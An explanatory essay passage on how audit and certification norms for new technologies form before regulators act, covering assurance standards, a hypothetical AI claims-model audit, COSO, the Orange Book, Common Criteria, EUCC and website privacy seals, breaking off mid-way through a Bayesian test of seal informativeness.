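# How audit norms for new technologies form before regulators define the criteria

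## What an audit needs, and where its criteria come from

In an audit, an outsider gathers evidence about something and reports whether it meets stated criteria. The best-known audits concern company accounts, but auditors now also examine data security, carbon emissions and artificial intelligence (AI). Audit norms are shared expectations about which criteria apply, what the audit covers, which tests the auditor runs, what the report looks like and who may sign it. Some norms come from law. But a new technology often reaches buyers years before any regulator decides how to check it, and buyers want some reassurance in the meantime, so accountants, consultants, certifiers and industry associations write many of the norms themselves.

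Some of these rules become de facto standards, which most buyers and sellers follow although no law requires them to. Some also turn into checkbox compliance, in which companies produce the documents an audit requires without achieving the audit's purpose. A rule can do both, since a whole industry can adopt an audit that doesn't change what its companies do.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

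Auditors sell assurance, which is an independent practitioner's conclusion, based on evidence, about whether something meets stated criteria. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets the general rules for assurance on anything other than historical financial statements. It comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide.

An engagement needs at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users, or relying parties, such as customers, investors or regulators, act on the report. Someone must also measure the subject against the criteria, and someone must hire the practitioner. These two roles can fall to separate people or to the same ones. For example, a software vendor can own the product, measure its error rate and pay the auditor who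 checks the measurement, while the customer who relies on the report may have no say in how the product is measured or who audits it.

People must be able to identify the subject matter and measure it consistently. Before accepting the job, the practitioner must expect to be able to obtain enough evidence. The practitioner must then put the conclusion in a written report that identifies the criteria and summarises the work.

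Criteria are the benchmarks against which the practitioner judges the subject, and IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably affect the relying party's decision. Reliable criteria lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Vague expectations do not meet these requirements. For example, Brown (2026) writes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that nobody can audit the claim that an AI system is fair, but an auditor can check whether its selection rates for different demographic groups stay within a stated tolerance.

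Practitioners offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner tests until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion that the subject meets the criteria in all material respects ("material" means important enough to affect a reader's decisions). For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts more risk, perhaps relying more on staff interviews and less on tests of controls, and reports only that they noticed nothing to suggest a material error. IAASB lets limited assurance range from a gain in confidence that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports can reflect very different amounts of work. A practitioner who lacks enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

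At either depth, the conclusion can be clean or qualified. A qualified conclusion uses the words "except for" to identify a problem that does not undermine the rest. An adverse conclusion means the errors are both material and pervasive. A practitioner who cannot get the evidence may have to disclaim any conclusion.

Buyers also encounter the terms attestation, certification and accreditation. An attestation is an accountant's report giving an opinion on a subject or on the client's statement about it, such as the SOC 2 reports that cloud companies give customers. ISAE 3000 uses the word more narrowly, for engagements in which someone other than the practitioner measures the subject. If the practitioner measures it, the standard calls the work a "direct engagement". A certification is a certifier's statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. In accreditation, a higher body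 checks that the certifier or auditor is competent and impartial.

A certificate is only as useful as the standard behind it. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers an organisation's policies and processes but not how its product performs. Brown points out that a company can meet the standard and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs.

### One product, four reports

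Suppose a vendor sells insurers a model called ClaimSort, which pays some claims at once and holds others for a human investigator. Over a year the model handled 200,000 honest claims. It wrongly held 3,600 of the 180,000 written in English (2 percent) and 1,800 of the 20,000 written in Spanish, Vietnamese or Tagalog (9 percent in each language). Nobody disputes these figures, but the vendor and the auditor it hires still have to agree on criteria and scope.

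| Criterion | Scope | Finding | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model wrongly holds under 3 percent of honest claims | All claims | 2.7 percent | Clean |
| The model wrongly holds under 3 percent in every supported language | All claims | 2 percent in one language, 9 percent in three | Adverse |
| The model wrongly holds under 3 percent in every supported language | English claims only | 2 percent | Clean |
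| The vendor tests error rates every quarter and files the results | The vendor's procedures | Four tests, all on file | Clean |

All four reports are truthful. The second is adverse because the model fails in three of its four languages. If it had narrowly failed in only one small language, a qualified conclusion might have been enough. The conclusion also depends on the depth of the engagement. An auditor doing a limited engagement on the second row might draw a sample with hardly any non-English claims and honestly report that nothing had come to their attention.

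ISAE 3000 contains safeguards against this. A practitioner asked to report on one part of a subject should consider whether that part will meet users' needs, and whether the client is leaving out something more significant with worse results. That should raise doubts about the English-only scope. Criteria written specially for one engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report, and the IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to choose the criteria. An overall error rate might also fail the completeness test, at least for an insurer with many Spanish-speaking customers. But applying these safeguards depends on the professional judgement of the practitioner, whom the vendor is paying in this case.

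### Who settles the terms

Before an audit can become routine, somebody has to settle five things:

- the criteria, or what counts as passing;
- the scope, meaning which products, sites and period the audit covers;
- the method, including how much to test and what counts as evidence;
- the format of the report, including the level of assurance and who may read it;
- the permitted auditors, including their competence and their independence, which means freedom from interests, such as consulting for the client, that could sway the conclusion.

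For audits of listed companies in the United States, designated bodies are responsible for most of this. Private bodies draft many of the rules, even though this is the most heavily regulated kind of audit. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Financial Assurance* (2024) describes the arrangement as a possible model for AI. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the accounting principles that serve as criteria. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created in 2002, sets auditing standards, registers the firms that prepare audit reports, and inspects and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees both.

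Where no regulator has acted, others can fill each gap. The client and the auditor can fix the scope in their contract. Professional bodies can supply methods and report formats, since a general standard like ISAE 3000 already exists. A large customer can decide who may act as auditor by refusing reports from anyone else. Practitioners who are not accountants can use ISAE 3000 if they meet rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as the accountants' own. An accounting firm can meet that condition more easily than a newcomer can.

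The IAASB lists several possible sources of criteria, including legislators, recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process, groups that follow no such process, scholars, firms that sell proprietary criteria, and whoever prepares the information for the engagement at hand. The practitioner may presume that criteria are suitable if they are set by law, or if they come from a recognised expert body with a transparent process and are relevant to users' needs. Criteria from a private association that meets these conditions can therefore get the same presumption as criteria from a legislature. Criteria from the other sources take the practitioner more work to assess, and a new technology usually starts with those.

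Passing a law does not always settle the criteria either. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. By Brown's account, auditors could handle the procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because criteria for that barely existed, and each firm made up its own tests of what was sufficient. Brown's company, BABL AI, sells AI audits and had pressed the Commission to use ISAE 3000, so its verdict that the framework held up should carry less weight than a neutral observer's.

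### COSO: from private framework to federal rule

Internal control is a completed example. It consists of the checks inside a company, such as a second signature on large payments, that help keep its books reliable and its assets safe. The SEC set out the history in its final rule on the subject (Federal Register, 2003).

Accountants had been defining internal control since at least 1949. When Congress first required companies to maintain such controls, in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, it took the wording from an existing auditing standard. In 1985 a private body known as the Treadway Commission formed to study fraudulent financial reporting. Five associations sponsored it, representing public accountants, accounting academics, financial executives, internal auditors and management accountants. In 1987 the commission recommended that the sponsors reconcile the competing definitions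 of internal control. The sponsors, working as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), did this in a 1992 framework with five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Three years later the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote COSO's definition into its auditing standards.

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of listed companies to assess their internal control every year and report the results, and auditors to attest to that assessment. The SEC had to decide what "effective" control meant, and first proposed a definition from the auditing standards. Of the 25 people and organisations that commented on the definition, 14 opposed it, and several of them objected that it gave managers nothing to measure effectiveness against. The final rule required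 managers to use a suitable, recognised framework from a body that had followed due process, including wide public consultation. The SEC said COSO's framework met these requirements.

The SEC did not make the COSO framework compulsory, and named Canadian and English alternatives. But the law firm Perkins Coie's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Relating to Management's Report* told clients that COSO might be the only realistic standard available to American companies, many of which were already using it. COSO kept control of the text and updated it in 2013, as FM magazine reported in *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control* (2013).

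The SEC made some choices of its own in adopting the framework. It confined the rule to controls over financial reporting, leaving out most of what COSO had included about efficient operations and legal compliance. It barred managers from calling their controls effective if they had found even one material weakness, and it did not let them report merely that nothing had come to their attention to suggest the controls were ineffective. Existing practice shaped these choices too. The SEC chose the narrower scope partly because accountants had not traditionally examined controls beyond financial reporting. For its test of a suitable framework (free from bias, consistent, complete and relevant), it cited the accountants' own attestation standard in a footnote. The test covered how a framework was written and did not require evidence that companies using it had fewer frauds.

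### Two theories of how practice hardens

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argues that subjects have to be made auditable. Organisations build control systems and reporting structures so that an outsider will have something to inspect, and doing so changes the organisations. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power attributes this process to the audit trail, the chain of records that lets a checker trace a reported result back to its origin. People who keep these records every day come to treat them as the facts of performance, even when they know how much the records leave out. They also develop a habit of building more trails, for new subjects and beyond what anyone has required. Power uses this to explain why auditing keeps spreading despite decades of complaints.

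Auditors develop their methods by trial and error. Canning, O'Dwyer and Georgakopoulos studied practitioners at one of the Big Four accounting firms who were trying to make sustainability reports auditable. Their paper, *Processes of auditability in sustainability assurance*, summarises Power's earlier account, in which practitioners try out routines, negotiate over them and later codify the ones that last into a formal method. That method makes the work look legitimate and can hide how much of that work relied on intuition.

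If Power is right, early audits should focus on whatever produces records. The fourth ClaimSort report is the easiest of the four to produce because the vendor's own files contain all the evidence. Brown's description of the European platform audits also fits, but it is one account from an interested party, and Power's article presents a theoretical model that it does not test. Power does not claim that the effect is always harmful. Records can displace the purpose they were meant to serve, but they can also make a value visible enough for people to act on. The cost of caring for a patient, for example, was only an idea among health economists until accountants gave hospitals a way to record it.

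Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, studied what happens when a law exists but its requirements are unclear. Her theory of "legal endogeneity" holds that organisations' own compliance practices come to define what the law requires. Her main case is American employment discrimination law. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers facing ambiguous duties set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies, and these practices spread among employers. Lawyers told clients that such structures would protect them, then made the same argument in court. Judges began to treat the structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, although none of the statutes explicitly required them.

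*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures over the period, most readily when ruling on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on a structure without scrutinising it. This is decent evidence that judges deferred and that deference went along with employers' victories, but weaker evidence that deference caused them, since employers with better structures may also have had better cases. The two studies also draw on the same data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

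*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) identifies three conditions that encourage the process: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for organisations. New technologies often meet all three, with auditors and consultants as the intermediaries. COSO's history only partly fits the theory. The regulator took its criteria from existing practice, but it examined the framework against an explicit test and changed the framework's scope, which is more than the judges Edelman describes did when they deferred.

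Both theories describe how checkbox compliance can arise, but neither makes it inevitable. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, argues that managers' reworking of legal duties is not always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks when symbolic structures might work. Research that Krieger and colleagues cite suggests one answer. Agreements that held employers to concrete goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers in management, while diversity training and networking programmes, which employers can document just as easily, did little.

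## Software: control lists written by computer auditors and security ratings written by government

Software auditing has two origins. During the 1960s, auditors of company accounts found more and more of their evidence inside computers, and they wrote their own lists of what to check. The US Department of Defense, which wanted to buy computers that could protect military secrets, published detailed security criteria before any commercial market in security evaluations existed. These criteria drew on more than a decade of research and had official force, so their history is a good test of whether early government criteria can keep an audit from becoming a paperwork exercise.

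### Auditing around the computer and through it

An auditor who works "around" a computer checks some of its outputs without looking at the programs that produced them. EDP Analyzer's *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977; "EDP" stands for electronic data processing) criticized internal auditors for still doing this too often in the third decade of business computing. It gave the example of a Veterans Administration system that paid about 185,000 veterans in training programmes. When staff entered an incomplete record, the program filled the gaps with standard values and paid anyway, which led to overpayments of roughly $700,000. An auditor who compared those payments with the computer's own records could have found no discrepancies.

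Auditing "through" the computer means testing the program itself. The auditor reads its logic, runs transactions with known correct answers and checks who can alter the program or its data. The large accounting firms developed their own methods for this. *Automation and IT audit*, published in KPMG's in-house journal Compact, dates the firm's computer audit group to 1971–73 and describes a tool that found program branches that an auditor's test cases had not reached. Touche Ross summarised its manual on computer controls in *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973) and let outsiders use the summary.

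Popular histories often credit the Equity Funding fraud of 1973 with forcing auditors to examine computer systems. Equity Funding sold mutual fund shares together with life insurance, and customers borrowed against the shares to pay their premiums. Its managers invented policies and sold them to reinsurers. They then owed the reinsurers further premiums on those policies, so they invented more policies. At the end of 1972, about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on the company's books was fictitious.

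The computer was less important to the Equity Funding fraud than the fraud's reputation suggests. AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), from the American accountants' professional body, called it a "computer-assisted fraud". Staff made the main false entries by hand, then used the computer to spread them across the year and print supporting detail that clerks would have needed enormous effort to produce. The committee concluded that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given a reasonable chance of catching the fraud. The company's auditors sometimes failed at basic tasks. When the managers rented a fake bank office in Chicago to intercept a letter asking the bank to confirm $24 million of bonds, they waited in a panic for several days because the auditors had forgotten to post it.

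The details mostly support the committee in blaming the auditors rather than the standards, though a professional body has an obvious reason to do so. In 1975 a jury convicted three of the accountants involved. The committee did find one weakness, whose remedy also has nothing to do with computers: auditors did not normally write to policyholders to ask whether their policies existed.

### From Control Objectives to COBIT

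Computer auditors had already begun to organise. In October 1969 seven people in Los Angeles incorporated the EDP Auditors Association, now called ISACA. "Everyone was flying by the seat of their pants," one of them, Eugene Frank, recalled in ISACA's account of its founders. Four of the first five presidents worked for aerospace or insurance companies. The other, Bud Friedman, worked at the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand and started the association's *Control Objectives*, which appeared in 1975. A control objective states what a control should achieve, such as preventing anyone from changing the payroll program without approval, and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

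*A 25‐year retrospective on the IIA’s SAC projects* (Singleton and Flesher, 2003) found little literature on computer auditing from 1954 to 1977. In 1977 the Institute of Internal Auditors published a large study of computer controls, which Singleton and Flesher count among the major attempts to codify the field. IBM gave $500,000 for it. According to EDP Analyzer, the researchers wanted to know what leading organisations were doing about audit and control, rather than what they were thinking of doing, and they concentrated on companies that spent at least $22,000 a month renting equipment. Basing the study on existing practice fits Power's account of how audit methods form. It also meant that the habits of large computer users became the model for everyone else.

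According to ISACA's timeline, the association introduced a certificate of competence for auditors, the Certified Information Systems Auditor, in 1978, and more than 200 people earned it after the first exam in 1981. The association was writing norms for a job that most companies did not have. ISACA's *Computer Technology and Auditing* reports that only 15 percent of corporations in a 1977 poll had a computer audit function.

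In 1996 the association released COBIT (Control Objectives for Information and Related Technology), which merged 18 existing standards and similar sources. ISACA's *COBIT Over the Years* says that the framework was first designed solely for IT auditors. By 2000 the association was presenting it as a framework for managers, and by 2005 as one for governing a company's whole use of IT. A list of things for auditors to check had become a plan for what companies should build, much as Power's theory would predict.

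Sarbanes-Oxley increased demand for guidance on computer controls from 2002, because COSO's framework was general and much of the accounting ran on computers. ISACA says that companies increasingly turned to it for this guidance, and its membership grew from about 14,000 in 1994 to over 45,000 in 2004. This is good evidence that the norms spread, even though ISACA has an interest in saying so, but it doesn't show whether companies following COBIT had fewer errors or frauds than others.

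### The Orange Book and its classes

The Defense Department had a harder technical problem because its computers had begun to serve many users at once, some of whom had no clearance for the secrets on the same machine. In 1970 a task force concluded that no existing technology could make this safe. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces how the government went from paying for research on secure systems to evaluating commercial products. Steven Lipner commented on drafts of the criteria and later led Microsoft's programme for secure software development.

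The US Department of Defense set up a computer security centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981. On 15 August 1983 the centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a 117-page document known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. It became a formal department standard on 26 December 1985. Marvin Schaefer, one of the contributors, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the centre found flaws in the text during those two years but did not correct them, because the military services might have withdrawn their agreement if it had reopened the wording.

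Products could receive one of seven ratings:

| Class | Name | Main features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Minimal protection | Little or no security |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users decide who may open their files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | The system also identifies individual users and logs what they do |
| B1 | Labelled security protection | The system labels data by sensitivity and enforces clearances |
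| B2 | Structured protection | Designers also look for hidden channels that could leak data; relatively resistant to penetration |
| B3 | Security domains | Highly resistant to penetration |
| A1 | Verified design | The same functions as B3, with a formal specification and verification of the design |

The biggest step was from C2 to B1. In a C2 system, the owner of a file can share it with anyone. In a B1 system, the clearance rules override the owner, so a program running for someone with Top Secret clearance cannot copy a Top Secret paragraph into a file that a colleague with only Secret clearance can read. The centre regarded B1 as "training wheels" and expected vendors to get their existing products rated C2, add labels, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that military users needed.

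Each class combined security features with a required depth of checking. An agency could simply ask for "a B2 system", and vendors had only a few targets to build for. But the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) pointed out that a vendor earned no credit for anything the classes did not include. Businesses often cared more about preventing improper changes to records than about secrecy, yet a system with strong protection against such changes might get no better rating for it.

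### Evaluation by government teams

The centre carried out the evaluations itself, with teams of government staff and employees of federally funded research organisations such as MITRE. The teams reviewed the vendor's proposal, commented while the product was in development, analysed the design, and then tested the finished product and tried to break into it. Products that passed went on a public list. Under a further programme, vendors of C2 and B1 products could release new versions without repeating the whole evaluation.

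Progress was slow, partly because nobody had settled what the terms meant. In 1988 a contributor to the centre's online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security." According to Schaefer, even the authors often disagreed when evaluators asked them about a term, so the centre began to issue formal interpretations, rather like case law. Each took weeks, months or even years, and a vendor might have to choose a design before the ruling arrived. Interpretations also tended to add requirements, which people in the field called "criteria creep".

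IBM's product RACF received only a C1 rating in 1984, although a 1982 draft had named it as an example of C2. Lipner recalls that RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones, while Schaefer says the reason was that customers could switch off the audit log. Since two insiders remember different reasons for the rating, vendors probably found the criteria hard to predict.

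Lipner's table of evaluations shows that the centre completed between two and four a year until 1991. In 1987 the government told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92", and the annual count later peaked at 17 in 1994. Of the 76 evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 were at B2 or above. Some of these were repeat evaluations of the same product. C2 became a standard that most large vendors met, but this took a government purchasing rule.

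The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on more because they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to judge them. Many vendors had never kept such documents up to date, so they hired people to write them. Lipner says these documents served to satisfy the evaluators rather than to guide the developers. Vendors could meet the demand for evidence without changing how they built their systems. This was checkbox compliance, and it arose under official criteria, with government evaluators who did not depend on fees from vendors.

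### Why the scheme died

Lipner gives several reasons for the end of the Orange Book. Customers did not want its central feature, the mandatory clearance rules. In a Navy experiment with a secure message system, the rules proved almost unusable for email at several levels of secrecy, and commercial buyers had little use for them. The government market alone was too small to make vendors build such systems. Digital Equipment cancelled the evaluation of its high-security product in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product, and IBM gave its B2 version of the Xenix operating system to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it. The centre also evaluated only American vendors' products. European governments wrote their own criteria, and companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through evaluation twice.

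Lipner judges that the scheme's costs outweighed its benefits, though he accepts that it made vendors more aware of security. Most large vendors obtained C2 ratings, and the features C2 required are now common. He considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway. His account of the process deserves some confidence because Schaefer, who worked on the government's side, describes similar delays and shifting requirements.

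The ratings also covered few of the conditions in which customers used the products. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned C2, but only with networking and the floppy disk drive disabled and with very restrictive permissions on files and settings, according to Webster, in *TheRegister*. A Microsoft product manager added that the rating depended on the computer being in a locked room, since anyone who removed the hard disk could get at all the data. An office that bought the system to share files over a network was therefore running a configuration that the evaluators had not rated. In 1991 the National Research Council found that no rated computer had been evaluated with network software, and that adding it formally voided the rating. The ClaimSort report that covered only English claims likewise left out some of the conditions in which customers used the product.

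### The Common Criteria and the vendor's target

In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, whose version 2.0 appeared in May 1998. A vendor could now hope to use one evaluation in many countries. Commercial laboratories took over the evaluations, supervised by a government scheme that approved the laboratories and issued the certificates. Caplan and Stuart, in *Common Criteria Evaluations in the US*, called this "a new concept" in America. The vendor chose and paid the laboratory.

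An evaluation depends on three things. A protection profile sets out the security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. Buyers, industry groups or governments can write one. A security target states which parts of a specific product the laboratory will examine, in which configuration, which threats the product should resist and what the evaluators may assume about its surroundings. The vendor writes the target, either to match a protection profile or from scratch. An Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, sets how thoroughly the laboratory examines the product. EAL1 involves basic functional testing, EAL4 adds a methodical review of the design, and EAL7 requires formal verification of the design.

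The level measures the depth of the examination but not its breadth. Suppose a vendor took an operating system configured like the rated version of NT 3.5 and wrote a target that covered logins, file permissions and the audit log, but left out networking and assumed a locked room and trustworthy users. If the laboratory did everything that EAL4 requires, the system would earn an EAL4 certificate. A rival that submitted its product with networking switched on, but paid for only an EAL2 evaluation, would look weaker to a buyer who compared the two numbers, even though its certificate covered more of ordinary use.

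A careful buyer can learn more from the target than from a bare "C2" rating. A buyer can also insist on a protection profile, which keeps the vendor from quietly dropping the difficult requirements. The NSA hoped buyers would do so. AFCEA's *Security Product Trust Demands Laboratory Test and Evaluation* describes a planned rule that the Defense Department would buy only evaluated security products. Officials expected the rule to draw industry toward testing against profiles. But a profile helps only if it covers the uses that matter to buyers.

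### Criticism of the laboratories, and the defence

Paying the laboratory gives the vendor some influence over it. A laboratory that asks awkward questions risks losing the next contract to a less demanding one, although it could also lose its government approval if it passed poor work. Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations*, by a researcher who had tracked published evaluations back to 1984, notes that the security engineer Ross Anderson was unimpressed by the British process. The incentive alone does not show how often laboratories gave way to it. The Orange Book teams, whose pay did not come from vendors, had also produced plenty of paperwork.

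Vendors complained more about time and money. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, cites studies that put a typical evaluation at two years and $250,000. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco representative said that certification and accreditation commonly took 10 to 18 months and should take six at most. The head of a testing laboratory replied that testing could take as little as two to four weeks and that vendors should have it done during development. Both may have been right, since testing is only one part of certification and many vendors started late.

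Defenders thought the scheme did some good. Smith, an expert whom Jackson quotes, said that evaluations produce more secure products and that the real question was whether they were worth the price. If they were not, vendors would avoid them and nobody would benefit. Audrey Dale, who directed the American scheme, acknowledged the industry's frustration but told GCN (2007) that the scheme could change only so far because the government needed security.

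Lipner disagrees about the benefit. From the late 1990s, independent researchers published security holes in commercial products, and he says that evaluated products proved no better under attack than others. He cites a presentation at the Common Criteria's own 2008 conference but gives no figures, and Jackson gives none for Smith's claim either. Stronger evidence comes from the scheme's own members, who had reason to defend it but later concluded that the detailed examinations, with all the design documents these required, had brought no benefit. By then governments had been writing criteria for commercial software for at least two decades, and their early start, expert authors and official authority had not prevented checkbox compliance.

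The members moved to narrower and more prescriptive rules, which specify particular security features and the exact tests for each. In 2014 the American scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not add enough security to justify their cost, and that it would test only specified features from then on. Exact tests should make it harder for a vendor to gain from picking a lenient laboratory, because two laboratories running the same test ought to get the same result. In the IAASB's terms, the criteria became more reliable but somewhat less complete, since a product can pass every listed test and still fail in a way that none of them covers.

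### The European scheme in 2026

The European Union has since built its own certification scheme, EUCC, on the Common Criteria. It is the first scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, and every member state recognises its certificates, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity certification framework*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says certifiers have been able to issue them since February 2025. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* reports that the older national schemes in the EU lost the power to issue new certificates at the start of March 2026. EUCC is therefore now the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition inside the Union.

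A Common Criteria certificate describes a product as it stood when the laboratory examined it. The new scheme, EUCC, tries to fix this weakness by requiring monitoring, vulnerability management and disclosure for as long as the certificate is valid. It also lets private companies act as certification bodies, not only as laboratories. The testing company atsec runs one such body, which has approved two of atsec's own laboratories and will work with them on projects. Atsec says that the certification body is accredited and that the laboratories were completing their own accreditation, so outsiders check both, but one corporate group can still examine a product and then certify the result. In *Our First EUCC Certificate*, atsec announced that its first certificate went to a file-erasing program, at EAL2.

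By late August 2026 ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* listed 74 certificates. Of about two dozen on one page, most were for chips, smart cards and similar devices, a few were for network equipment, and none were for a desktop operating system. This kind of evaluation probably suits a chip better than an office computer. A passport chip does a few fixed things and its holder cannot reconfigure it, so a security target can cover nearly everything it will do in use. A security target for an office computer would have to leave out most of what its owner does with it.

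## Privacy seals on websites

Software evaluations served mainly government agencies and large companies, whose staff could study a security target. A website's privacy practices affect anyone who visits it, and in the late 1990s American industry groups began offering visitors a logo instead of a report. The groups licensed these "privacy seals" to websites that agreed to follow certain rules. They wanted to reassure online shoppers and show Congress that it did not need to pass a law.

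### An alternative to legislation

TRUSTe, the largest scheme, began in July 1996 as eTRUST. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, led the founding coalition, which included the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG. The founders described their plan in papers collected in NTIA's *Technology and Privacy Policy*. Esther Dyson, who chaired the project, called self-regulation worthwhile both in itself and as a way to avoid government regulation. A website would display one of three marks. The first meant it collected personal data only for billing and transactions, the second that it used the data but did not pass it on, and the third that it might give the data to others if it explained how. An approved auditing firm would examine each site before it could post a mark. Dyson thought the accounting firms, which stood to earn fees from the work, should fund as much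 of the scheme as possible, rather than the websites.

TRUSTe soon replaced the three marks with a single seal. *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (Connolly, 2008) quotes the explanation that no site wanted an icon showing that its privacy was bad, and that the icons looked too similar. The seal now meant only that a site had a privacy policy and that TRUSTe knew of no violation of it. A site that openly sold its visitors' data could carry the same seal as one that kept the data to itself. Each site wrote most of the criteria for its own certification, much as a software vendor does when it writes its own security target.

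Meanwhile the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was losing patience with voluntary efforts. It surveyed more than 1,400 websites in 1998, as Landesberg and Mazzarella recount in *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), an FTC report to Congress. In the main sample, 92 percent of sites collected personal information and only 14 percent disclosed anything about their practices. The agency's chairman said in an FTC announcement that voluntary efforts "have not met with great success", and the agency gave Congress a model law to consider if industry did not improve.

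Industry responded quickly. A coalition of online companies and trade associations published privacy guidelines in June 1998, and TRUSTe built them into its licence that December. New licensees had to meet standards for notice, choice, access and security. TRUSTe reviewed sites' privacy statements and planted traceable entries in their databases to check whether they honoured removal requests. It could call in an auditing firm if it suspected a breach, a much weaker check than the advance audit Dyson had described. In March 1999 the Council of Better Business Bureaus launched a rival seal, BBBOnLine, which required applicants to complete a compliance questionnaire and join a system for resolving complaints.

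Websites paid for both the BBBOnLine and TRUSTe seals. BBBOnLine initially charged $150 to $3,000 a year, depending on sales. An archived TRUSTe fact sheet lists $3.1 million in seal revenue as of the end of 2004 and includes AOL and Microsoft among its sponsors. Both companies also held TRUSTe seals.

In July 1999 the FTC voted 3–1 to send Congress a report in which Landesberg and Mazzarella called the seals "an encouraging development" and advised against legislation for the time being. But the FTC thought it too early to judge how well any of the seal programs would enforce their rules. TRUSTe had more than 500 licensees, while BBBOnLine had only 42 and the accountants' WebTrust seal had 19. In an industry-funded survey of 361 busy sites, only 10 percent had posted disclosures that touched on all four of notice, choice, access and security.

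The FTC changed its position within a year. In May 2000 it criticised self-regulation and asked for new legislation, as FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation* reported. Congress did not pass a general privacy law, and the seals stayed on sale.

### Breaches outside the scope

Several of TRUSTe's early controversies were about what its seal covered. In 1999 users discovered that RealNetworks' music player was secretly collecting data on what they listened to. RealNetworks held a TRUSTe seal, but TRUSTe declined to investigate because the player was software and not a website. It gave a similar answer when Microsoft software sent hardware identification numbers to Microsoft whether or not users had agreed. When privacy advocates complained that AOL had given members' details to telemarketers, AOL and TRUSTe replied that the seal covered aol.com but not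 members.aol.com. Someone glancing at a seal was unlikely to guess which domain it covered, whereas a professional buyer could look up which configuration of Windows NT 3.5 had earned its rating.

The criteria were also weak. According to Connolly, the privacy commissioners of Ontario and Australia compared the three most popular seals with the privacy guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and found that none fully met the guidelines. None required sites to limit the data they collected, for example. TRUSTe's chief executive said that companies would not join if it required each user's explicit consent to every use of personal data. That is probably true, and a scheme that depends on voluntary fees can therefore end up with criteria that its customers already meet.

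Connolly could find only one major company that TRUSTe had expelled in more than eleven years: Gratis Internet, which offered free iPods and sold data on 7.2 million people to an email marketer. TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and found no violation of its privacy policy, then terminated it in February 2005. TRUSTe defended its record by saying that it aimed to fix problems, not kick sites out. Connolly compiled his cases largely from news of scandals, so we can't tell from them how often TRUSTe quietly got a site to improve. They do show that a company was unlikely to lose its seal, even after its breach had made the news.

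### Edelman's test of the seals

Benjamin Edelman, then an economics doctoral student, looked for a way to measure whether a seal gave visitors any useful information about a site. (He is not Lauren Edelman, who developed the theory of legal endogeneity.) He suspected adverse selection, in which operators of untrustworthy sites are especially keen to get a seal because they have the most to gain from looking respectable. If the certifier checks little, they will get one. He posted his results in 2006 and published a revised version as Edelman (2009), *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*.

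The test starts from Bayes' rule. Let t mean that a site is trustworthy and s that it carries the seal. A visitor who sees the seal should update to

P(t|s) = P(s|t) × P(t) / P(s).

The seal is good news only if P(t|s) is higher than P(t), which requires P(s|t) to be higher than P(s). Since P(s) is an average of the rates at which trustworthy and untrustworthy sites carry the seal, this happens exactly when

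P(s|t) > P(s|not t).

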